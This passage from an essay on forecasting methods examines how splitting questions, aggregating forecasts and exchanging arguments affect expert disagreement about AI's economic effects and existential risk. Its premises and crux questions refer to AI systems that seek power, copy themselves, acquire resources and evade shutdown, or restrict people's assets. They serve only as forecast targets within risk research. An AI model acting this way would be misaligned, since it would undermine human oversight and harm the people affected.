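| Area of the US | 34 | 1.7 | 200 | 2.3 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 | 23 | 71 |
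| Athletic shoes made per year | 20 | 16 | 100 | 12 |
| Car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 | 15 | 52 |
| Men's trousers made per year | 17 | 10 | 100 | 29 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 46 | 6.9 | 2,000 | 7.8 |

Splitting improved accuracy for five of the last six answers, which are in the millions or billions, but reduced it for three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain for the large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but this is the median difference between the two error columns. The median ratio between the columns is about four, and only three of the five improvements were statistically significant.

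The immigration question shows how splitting can fail. The true answer was 2,800 a year, and the middle half of the answers reached by splitting ran from about 4,000 to 550,000. The parts were just as hard to estimate as the whole, and their errors weren't independent.

Reviews of the research are more favourable. Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, cite MacGregor's finding, from 15 tests in three studies, that splitting reduced errors by 42% when uncertainty was high. Tessier and Armstrong (2015), in *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change*, cite a review of 16 forecasting studies in which splitting always improved accuracy, by an average of 35% in the eight studies that measured the effect. In their own test on hotel sales, splitting reduced errors by an average of 37%, but much of that gain came from averaging two estimates of current sales, which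 isn't really a benefit of splitting. Armstrong took part in most of this research, and his 1994 experiment shows that splitting doesn't always help.

All these studies tested single best estimates. In 1993, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin tested whether splitting a question also improves probability distributions, and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration. Participants did report that the parts were easier to estimate than the whole, so parts that feel easier do not necessarily produce a better distribution. MacGregor and Armstrong found that splitting made people less confident but improved their calibration only slightly. People who answered directly thought that 38.9% of their answers were within 10% of the truth, when only 10.9% were. With split questions, the figures were 32.6% and 9.0%.

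### Accuracy without agreement

The two spread columns are the best evidence here on the second claim, that splitting a question makes people agree. The spread narrowed for five questions, greatly for the area of the United States and the wheat harvest, and widened for the other five. Splitting can therefore produce agreement, but it does not do so reliably.

The question about car accidents shows that answers can become more accurate while agreeing less. The true number was 24.1 million. The middle half of the direct answers ran from 100,000 to 1.5 million, so people agreed fairly well on numbers that were far too low. The middle half of the split answers ran from 1.2 million to 63 million, a much wider range that includes the truth. An analyst who chose the method with more agreement would therefore have chosen the less accurate one. The typical error of 1.9 can't be right, because a quarter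 of the split answers were at least 20 times too low, but the improvement is still clear.

MacGregor and Armstrong nonetheless recommend using the direct question if its answers are less spread out. That is reasonable when disagreement is mostly noise, but it would have been a mistake for car accidents, and nobody could check whether it was a mistake for a question about AI's value.

### A chain of premises for existential risk

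The best-known decomposition in the debate about AI risk comes from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the probability that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
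|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, plan, and understand their situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
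| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised the estimate to over 10% in 2022.

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and estimate the probabilities of the same premises. Their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a nearly four-million-fold difference. Sharing a list of premises didn't make the reviewers agree. They might have been even further apart without it, but nobody had first asked a similar group for direct estimates to compare with theirs.

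Long chains of premises also turn modest differences into large ones. Someone who gives each of six premises a 90% chance ends up at 53%, and someone who gives each a 50% chance ends up at 1.6%. Their estimates differ by less than a factor of two on each premise but by a factor of 34 on the final answer. This is the same problem as shared errors in a product, since a reviewer who is more worried about one premise will often be more worried about the others.

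Critics of such chains argue that they make the final probability too low. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and attributes it to three errors. People often forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps have happened, which usually makes the later steps more likely. They are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%. They also overlook routes to the same outcome that don't pass through every step. The standard example is Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2%.

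One failed forecast is weak evidence, but the second reason can be checked with arithmetic. Suppose an expert should give each of six premises a 99% chance. The product is then 94%, but if the expert says 90% each time to sound cautious, it falls to 53%.

The same caution can also push a product up, because people who avoid extreme percentages overstate very small factors. This may explain why most split answers were too high for the questions about Argentine immigrants and bank failures. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether the true factors are close to one or close to zero. When an expert finds the premises in a chain plausible, the bias will usually be downward.

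The choice of outcome to describe as a chain also matters. Soares argued in 2022 that catastrophe is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures would be enough to cause it. On this view, the good outcome should be described as a chain. If it requires six things to go right, each with an 80% chance given that the earlier ones did, its probability is 26%, leaving 74% for everything else. An interviewer can ask for both chains and for a direct estimate. If the probabilities of catastrophe and of a good outcome add up to much less than 100%, the expert has either left out some routes to those outcomes or expects something in between.

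### Three averages of the same answers

In October 2022, a writer using the name Froolow posted *Dissolving AI Risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, an essay that combined a group of forecasters' probabilities for each of Carlsmith's premises. Froolow borrowed the method from a well-known paper on why we see no signs of alien civilizations. A simulation picked one forecaster's probability at random for each premise, multiplied the probabilities together, and repeated this many times. Froolow's headline estimate of the risk was about 1.6%, and he or she concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is well below 3%.

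Readers disputed the use of a geometric mean for the headline figure. This is the average used in the logarithmic pool, and it is lower than the ordinary mean unless everyone gives the same answer. Readers also objected that the simulation treated answers to different premises as unrelated, although a person who gives a high probability to one premise tends to give high probabilities to the rest.

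Each step can matter a lot. Suppose half the forecasters give each of six premises a 90% chance and the other half give each a 30% chance. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 53% for the first group and 0.07% for the second.

| Method | Keeping each person's answers together | Mixing answers from different people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 27% | 4.7% |
| Geometric mean | 2.0% | 2.0% |

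Mixing the answers lowers the ordinary mean to less than a fifth of its original value, because a chain of six 90% answers becomes rare. Mixing doesn't change the geometric mean, which is already very low.

If each group is equally likely to be correct, 27% is the right number for a bet on whether the catastrophe happens. It may well be true that the risk is "probably" below 3%, but that doesn't make it safe to act as if it were 3%. Froolow's distribution is more useful than a single average for deciding what to study, because it shows that research would be very valuable if it could determine which kind of world we live in.

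No one can test which of these methods is more accurate for existential risk. More recent work has mostly applied decomposition to things people can measure, such as economic growth or the number and cost of cyberattacks.

### Economic forecasts in three scenarios

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used branches in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* to find out what forecasters disagree about. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 2.5% of the experts they contacted joined the sample, so they weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of those invited.

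Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, using scenarios similar to LEAP's. In the slow scenario, for example, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a skilled person a day, and in the moderate one it can do nearly all of those that take five days. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it.

Respondents then gave a median for each economic outcome overall and under each scenario. For some outcomes, they also gave 10th and 90th percentiles, but only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario. The table shows the median forecasts for 2050 in the United States. In each cell, the first number is the overall forecast and the second is the forecast under the rapid scenario.

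| Group | Annual GDP growth | Adults in the labor force | Wealth held by the richest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent value | 2.4% | 62.6% | 71.2% |
| Economists | 2.5%, 3.5% | 58.3%, 55.0% | 75%, 80% |
| AI experts | 3.0%, 5.3% | 60.0%, 54.0% | 75%, 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5%, 4.0% | 58.2%, 54.6% | 74.5%, 75% |
| Public | 2.8%, 4.5% | 60.0%, 57.7% | 75%, 80% |

Growth of 3.5% would be high for a rich country, but the United States grew faster than that for two decades after the Second World War. In their written reasons, the economists mention slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, an aging population and trade wars. The sign of AI's effect again depends on how one measures value. The economists expected rapid progress to raise the typical household's income in 2050 from about $93,000 to $100,000, but to lower average life satisfaction slightly, from 6.7 to 6.5 out of 10.

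Recombining the branches gives almost the same answer as asking directly. The economists' average probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress were 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, and their median growth forecasts for the late 2020s in those scenarios were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. The weighted average is 2.5%, which is also their median overall forecast. The match is partly by design, because Karger and colleagues checked answers for consistency and invited people to fix contradictions. It shows that the economists were coherent, but it can't show that splitting the question made them more accurate.

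### Where the disagreement lies

Karger and colleagues wanted to test Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters mostly agree about economics and disagree about how quickly AI will improve. If so, their forecasts should converge when they all assume the same scenario.

To check this, Karger and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's percentiles and pooled the curves. They then divided the variance of the pooled distribution into parts. Let Y be the outcome, R whether progress is rapid or not, and I a forecaster chosen at random. Then

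V[Y] = E[V(Y | R, I)] + E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + V(E[Y | R]),

where E is an average and V is a variance. The first term is each forecaster's own uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario. The second is disagreement between forecasters about the average outcome in that scenario. The third is the variance due to not knowing which scenario will happen.

The third term has two parts as well. If pᵢ is forecaster i's probability of rapid progress, and Δ is the gap between the pooled average outcomes with and without it, then

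V(E[Y | R]) = Δ² × (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) + Δ² × (variance of pᵢ).

The first part is forecasters' own uncertainty about the scenario, and the second is their disagreement about it.

In an example from the study, forecaster A thinks rapid progress is 40% likely, and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it. Forecaster B thinks it is 10% likely, and expects growth of 6% with it and 2.4% without it. Both are fairly sure of their growth forecasts within each scenario. The pooled average is 7.6% with rapid progress and 2.24% without it. A's forecast has more weight in the first figure because A gave rapid progress a higher probability. The 5.36-point gap between these averages accounts for 89% of the total variance. That 89% includes disagreement about which scenario will occur, which accounts for 11% of the total. Disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for another 3%. If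 real forecasters were like A and B, Cunningham would be right.

They turned out to be very different. The table shows the results for 2050, where "all experts" means the economists and AI experts together.

| Forecast | Own uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement within a scenario | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, economists | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
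| GDP growth, AI experts | 65.1% | 31.1% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| GDP growth, all experts | 69.1% | 26.3% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, superforecasters | 78.3% | 18.2% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Labor force participation, all experts | 44.7% | 51.5% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

About 5% of the variance in the experts' combined forecasts of GDP growth comes from uncertainty about whether AI progress will be rapid. Another 26% comes from disagreement among experts about average growth in each AI progress scenario, and the remaining 69% comes from each expert's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario.

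Splitting the question by the speed of AI progress didn't bring these experts into agreement, because they disagreed mostly about how quickly firms would adopt AI, whether new jobs would replace old ones, and how governments would respond. Those questions would probably make better branches. Some researchers have built conditional trees for AI risk to find the questions whose answers would change a forecast most.

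A comparison with another panel supports the same conclusion. In February 2026, the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the survey. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the probability given by the median economist in the main study. Yet both groups had a median overall forecast of 2.5% growth for the late 2020s, and their median growth forecasts assuming rapid progress were also close, at 3.0% and 3.3%.

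### What the method may have missed

The result depends on how the researchers grouped the scenarios. They merged slow and moderate progress into one branch because they hadn't asked for enough percentiles to separate them. A quarter of economists gave slow progress less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The calculation counts the effect of this disagreement as disagreement about economics. But the effect is probably small for the economists, because their median growth forecasts for 2050 were close, at 2.0% with slow progress and 2.8% with moderate progress. If their views on how to divide the merged branch have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the effect accounts for about 1% of the total variance, compared with the 19.4% that the study attributes to disagreement within scenarios.

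Respondents may also have imagined different things under the same label. One might take "rapid" to mean AI that barely outperforms people, while another might take it to mean something far more powerful. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it had a limited effect, because the respondents who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks than in robotics.

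A bigger problem is how the researchers treated extreme growth. They fitted a normal distribution, which is symmetric and has thin tails, to each person's GDP answers. The economists' median 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth in 2050 under rapid progress were 1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0%, so the upper half of the range was wider than the lower half. A normal curve centred on 3.5% with the same distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles has a standard deviation of 2.3 points and gives growth above 20% a probability of about one in a trillion. No economist gave such an estimate, and some growth models predict much faster growth if AI can replace most human labor. Karger and colleagues cite a review that puts the chance of such "explosive" growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI of this kind arrives.

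They also capped growth at 10% a year when calculating the variance, to stop a few extreme answers from dominating it. But a quarter of the AI experts gave a median of 10% or more for 2050 under rapid progress. With the cap, an expert who expects 10% and one who expects 30% count the same. The cap also shrinks Δ, the gap between scenarios, which the formula squares. If removing the cap raised Δ from 2 to 5 points, the variance between scenarios would be more than six times as large, although the variance within the rapid scenario would also grow.

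The cap and the normal curves make sense for describing where most of the experts' probability lies. They would be a poor choice for the value of AI, because its mean may depend mainly on outcomes beyond the 90th percentile. To learn whether experts disagree about those outcomes, an analyst would have to ask about them directly and leave the answers uncapped.

The method also fails for people whose answers contradict one another. The analyst doesn't ask for percentiles in the merged branch, so its variance has to be worked out from the overall forecast and the rapid one. Suppose someone's overall forecast has a variance of 4, but they think rapid progress is 50% likely and their forecast for that case has a variance of 16. Rapid progress alone would contribute 8 to the overall variance, so the other branch would need a negative variance, which is impossible. For GDP growth in 2050, Karger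 and colleagues had to drop 16% of the economists and 40% of the public for this reason. An interviewer could instead point out the contradiction and ask which number is wrong.

People can disagree about policy even when their forecasts are similar. The public's growth forecasts were close to the economists', but 57.1% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists. Some of this gap may come from different beliefs about what the policy would do. The economists expected it to raise labor force participation by one or two percentage points without affecting growth, yet most did not support it. To find out why, the researchers would have to ask about costs and values as well as scenarios.

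## What happens when disagreeing forecasters exchange arguments

Splitting a question can show two forecasters where they disagree without giving either a reason to change their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked people with opposing views on AI risk to persuade one another, first over four months and then over eight weeks. Few participants changed their views much. The second project also measured which future events would change their minds, and by how much.

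### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to its recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, participants would work in teams and write explanations to move other people's views in the right direction. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

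The 169 participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the fourth and last stage, each mixed team also saw another team's forecasts and reasons. The table shows the final median forecasts for 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
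| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The figures for AI come from the AI experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. The tournament's later results didn't settle the disagreement either, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

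Critics offered a simpler explanation, that the participants never argued properly. One participant complained that team discussion dwindled, and another noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk before.

### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

The institute designed a smaller project, an adversarial collaboration, to answer these criticisms. In this format, opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which ran in April and May 2023 with 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The main question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse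 that keeps either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organizers expected to answer above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. The way the skeptics were selected may make discussion look less effective than it is, because they had already been through four months of argument in the tournament, and anyone it had persuaded was ineligible.

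The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and each had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. The skeptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
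| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. It isn't clear that the skeptics persuaded them. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, and the group's mean fell slightly. There was no comparison group that went through the same two months without the discussion, so nobody can say how much of the change came from argument.

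Misunderstanding probably explains little of the remaining gap. In a closing survey, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists mostly matched. For example, both groups wrote that extinction would take many steps, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. But the skeptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out an argument on that group's own list, that *survival* requires many things to go right. The omission matters because a long chain of premises tends to make whatever it describes look unlikely, whether that is extinction or survival.

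### What a crux is worth

The two groups might have disagreed because they expected different things in the next few years. To find out, Rosenberg and colleagues had them look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's view on a larger question. The participants and organizers proposed about 250 ideas, and the organizers turned the best into 33 questions, nearly all about events by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what probability they would give to an existential catastrophe if it happened.

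A good crux has to be reasonably likely as well as important. Let p be a forecaster's current probability of catastrophe and c the probability of the crux event. Let p₁ be the probability of catastrophe if the event happens, and p₀ the probability if it doesn't. The forecaster only has to give the first three, because a consistent forecaster's p equals cp₁ + (1 − c)p₀. The crux's value of information is then

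c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p),

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), with logarithms to base 10. D is the improvement in the logarithmic score that someone should expect from changing a forecast from p to q, if q is right.

In an example from the study, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will move to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will move to 15.7%. D is 0.0080 for the first update and 0.0027 for the second, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045.

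That number means little by itself, so Rosenberg and colleagues divide it by the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For Alice, this maximum is 0.2 × log(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log(1/0.8) = 0.217. The crux is therefore worth 2.1% of the maximum to her, although learning that the crux event had happened would raise her estimate by 8 percentage points.

Suppose a skeptic gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance and thinks the same event is only 1% likely, but would raise the chance of catastrophe to 1% if the event happened. That is a tenfold increase, yet the crux is worth just 1.8% of the maximum, slightly less than it is worth to Alice. No crux could make such an increase likely, because a skeptic who saw more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% would already have to put catastrophe above 0.1%.

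### How far the best cruxes would close the gap

The table gives each group's median answers for five of the cruxes, with the concerned group's number first in every cell. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they aren't always exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1% | 22.8%, 0.10% |
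| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20%, 3% | 6%, 0.10% | 32.4%, 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 1% | 16.7%, 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 0.20% | 18.9%, 0.12% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 0.12% | 23.8%, 0.10% |

The median concerned participant's own best crux was worth 5.3% of the maximum, and the median skeptic's was worth 9.5%. Six of the questions were worth nothing to the median person in either group, including whether US economic growth will average at least 4% a year and whether the government will require tests of AI systems before release.

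Two people can learn from a crux without their forecasts getting closer, so Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each crux would reduce disagreement in each of the 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The best crux was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find the abilities in the first row of the table. It would reduce disagreement the most in 49 pairs.

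| | Chance of the finding | Risk now | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The two sides are now 22.7 percentage points apart. A positive finding would widen the gap to about 30.3 points, and its absence would narrow it to 19.2. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two sides' estimates of the chance of a positive finding into one, 22.2%, and conclude that the crux would remove 5.35% of the disagreement on average, measured on a logarithmic scale. In percentage points, the average gap would be about 21.7, a reduction of 4.6%.

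Even this modest convergence depends on whose probability of the finding one uses. With Blake's 15%, the average gap shrinks to 20.9 points. With Yael's 31.5%, it stays at 22.7, because a consistent forecaster can't expect their own estimate to fall on average, and Blake's estimate hardly changes either way. Blake expects the evidence to bring Yael closer because Blake gives the finding a lower chance than Yael does.

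Some evidence would push the groups further apart. If the alignment researchers don't halve their estimates, which both groups think is more likely, the concerned group will become more worried and most skeptics will ignore the result. For the median pair, this crux would increase disagreement by about 10%. The groups also disagreed about whether world output will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and every skeptic's forecast was below the lowest in the concerned group. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would imply. Of all 22, ten thought it would be a sign of higher risk, eight of lower risk, and four of neither. Some thought that AI this useful must be under control, while others thought it must be powerful enough to be dangerous.

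Resolving several cruxes together might narrow the gap more than resolving any single one. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about combinations, and we can't simply add the individual effects because many of the events would tend to occur together.

The forecasts behind these numbers are also unreliable. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that two incidents in which AI kills growing numbers of people would raise their estimate to 37%. The median answer to a similar question, after about an hour's thought, was 17%, which would lower their estimate. Concerned participants also tended to say that particular government policies wouldn't change their minds much, but several then lowered their forecasts because governments were paying attention to AI.

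### Better questions from interviews

If the cruxes were weak because participants had missed better ones, a more systematic search might find them. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person named an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The interviewer could then ask what would matter next if that event had happened, producing a branching tree of questions.

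The interviews led to 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how each answer would change their own forecasts, and did the same for popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The table shows the average value of information as a share of the maximum.

| Question | Source | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response fails (by 2050) | Interviews | 6.34% |
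| AI systems freeze many people's assets, stop them voting or restrict them in similar ways (by 2030) | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning (by 2030) | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success of "superalignment" research | Platform | 0.28% |
| A computer passes a strict Turing test | Platform | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, interview questions were nine times as informative on average. This is good evidence that the interview method finds better questions than choosing by popularity does, although platforms don't choose questions for this purpose. The results are less encouraging for resolving the dispute, because even the best question would leave these forecasters with about 94% of their uncertainty. With only eight raters, one strong reaction can also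 raise an average considerably.

McCaslin and colleagues found weak evidence that superforecasters and experts want to know different things. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm. Experts also valued those questions, but cared more than superforecasters did about whether researchers had aligned advanced AI with human intentions. There was a similar split in the adversarial collaboration. The skeptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of an AI that developers had to shut down for seeking power, while the concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment.

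### A thousand years and more kinds of harm

The groups looked less far apart when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and more kinds of harm. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers ran a survey on a set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
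|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

These are medians, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome and the skeptics gave 30%, but the skeptics expected it later. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the median concerned participant expected that by 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The skeptics' reasons for the delay included a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and a 20% chance that society develops such AI without using it widely.

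This agreement is real but easy to exaggerate. At least three-quarters of the concerned group still gave a higher chance of a bad outcome than the median skeptic did. Forecasts for the year 3000 may also reflect little more than uncertainty, and two groups that are both very uncertain tend to give similar numbers.

Widening the set of outcomes narrowed the gap between the final medians as a ratio but increased it in percentage points. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the medians differed by a factor of about 170, or 20 percentage points. For any of the bad outcomes by 2100, they differed by a factor of less than five, or 27 points. The longer period reduced the gap on both measures.

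The breakdown by type of outcome matters more than either total to someone who wants the whole distribution. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI will intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.02%. On most of the other outcomes, including futures with high human well-being, the two groups' medians were within a factor of ten of each other. The skeptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that people's misuse of AI will cause a large fall in well-being. So the groups disagree mainly about the worst outcomes and about timing, which a question about one event can't show.

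The expected loss still depends heavily on that tail. The medians for the three routes to extinction by 2100 sum to about 15.5% for the concerned group and 0.06% for the skeptics. If extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 and each lesser outcome as a loss of 100, the expected loss is about 155 + 19.5 = 174.5 for the concerned group and 0.6 + 7.5 = 8.1 for the skeptics, a factor of more than 20. If a lesser outcome were as bad as extinction, the factor would be less than five. An interviewer should therefore ask for probabilities by severity and by date, because experts who agree on the chance of "something bad" can still disagree widely about the mean.

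### Why so few people moved

Lack of time is a weak explanation for the continued disagreement. The skeptics worked more than twice as long as the concerned group, yet their median barely changed. People may need longer than eight weeks to absorb an unfamiliar way of thinking, but nothing in the results suggests that another month would have made much difference.

There is better evidence of distrust between the groups. The most informative crux for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the concerned group, whether alignment researchers would become less worried. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said such a change wouldn't affect their forecast at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that new evidence had appeared. That is reasonable,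 but it rules out the route to agreement in Aumann's theorem, where each person learns from the other's opinion.

The groups also had different starting points. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments usually fail. The concerned group often started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill everyone or that humanity will survive alongside something more intelligent than itself. Discussion gave them few new facts about AI, so even ideal Bayesians with such different priors might have changed their forecasts very little.

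Karger and colleagues favour the explanation that people in the tournament looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because nobody would be able to embarrass them with the true answer for decades. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. Both patterns could also arise without this bias. Someone who sincerely thinks the danger will come from much more advanced AI should make ordinary forecasts for next year, and people who mostly talk to like-minded colleagues will misjudge everyone else. The skeptics may also have reputations to protect.

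Distrust and different priors seem to be the best-supported explanations, but they are hard to separate because people judge one another's reasoning partly by whether its conclusions seem plausible. An experiment could help: an organizer could show all participants the same argument, telling half that it came from their own side and the rest that it came from the other side. If the attribution affected how much participants changed their forecasts, distrust or group loyalty would be part of the reason. Otherwise, different priors would be the more likely cause.

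### Where discussion has changed minds

Discussion sometimes narrows disagreement. In RAND's early Delphi exercise on atomic bombs, for example, the experts' estimates ended up much closer together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. The scientists rarely gave up their original theory, but some learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did.

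*AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) asked people with mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 and climate change to judge whether disputed factual claims were true. Some heard two AI systems argue opposite sides, while others heard a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer only half the time. The results suggest that debate can help people judge claims despite their prior beliefs. But forecasters who disagree about 2100 can't check the answers, as the researchers in this study could, or run an experiment together, as scientists in an adversarial collaboration can. This is probably why they had to look for cruxes.

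Most of the cruxes resolve by 2030, and the organizers can then see whether people update as they said they would.
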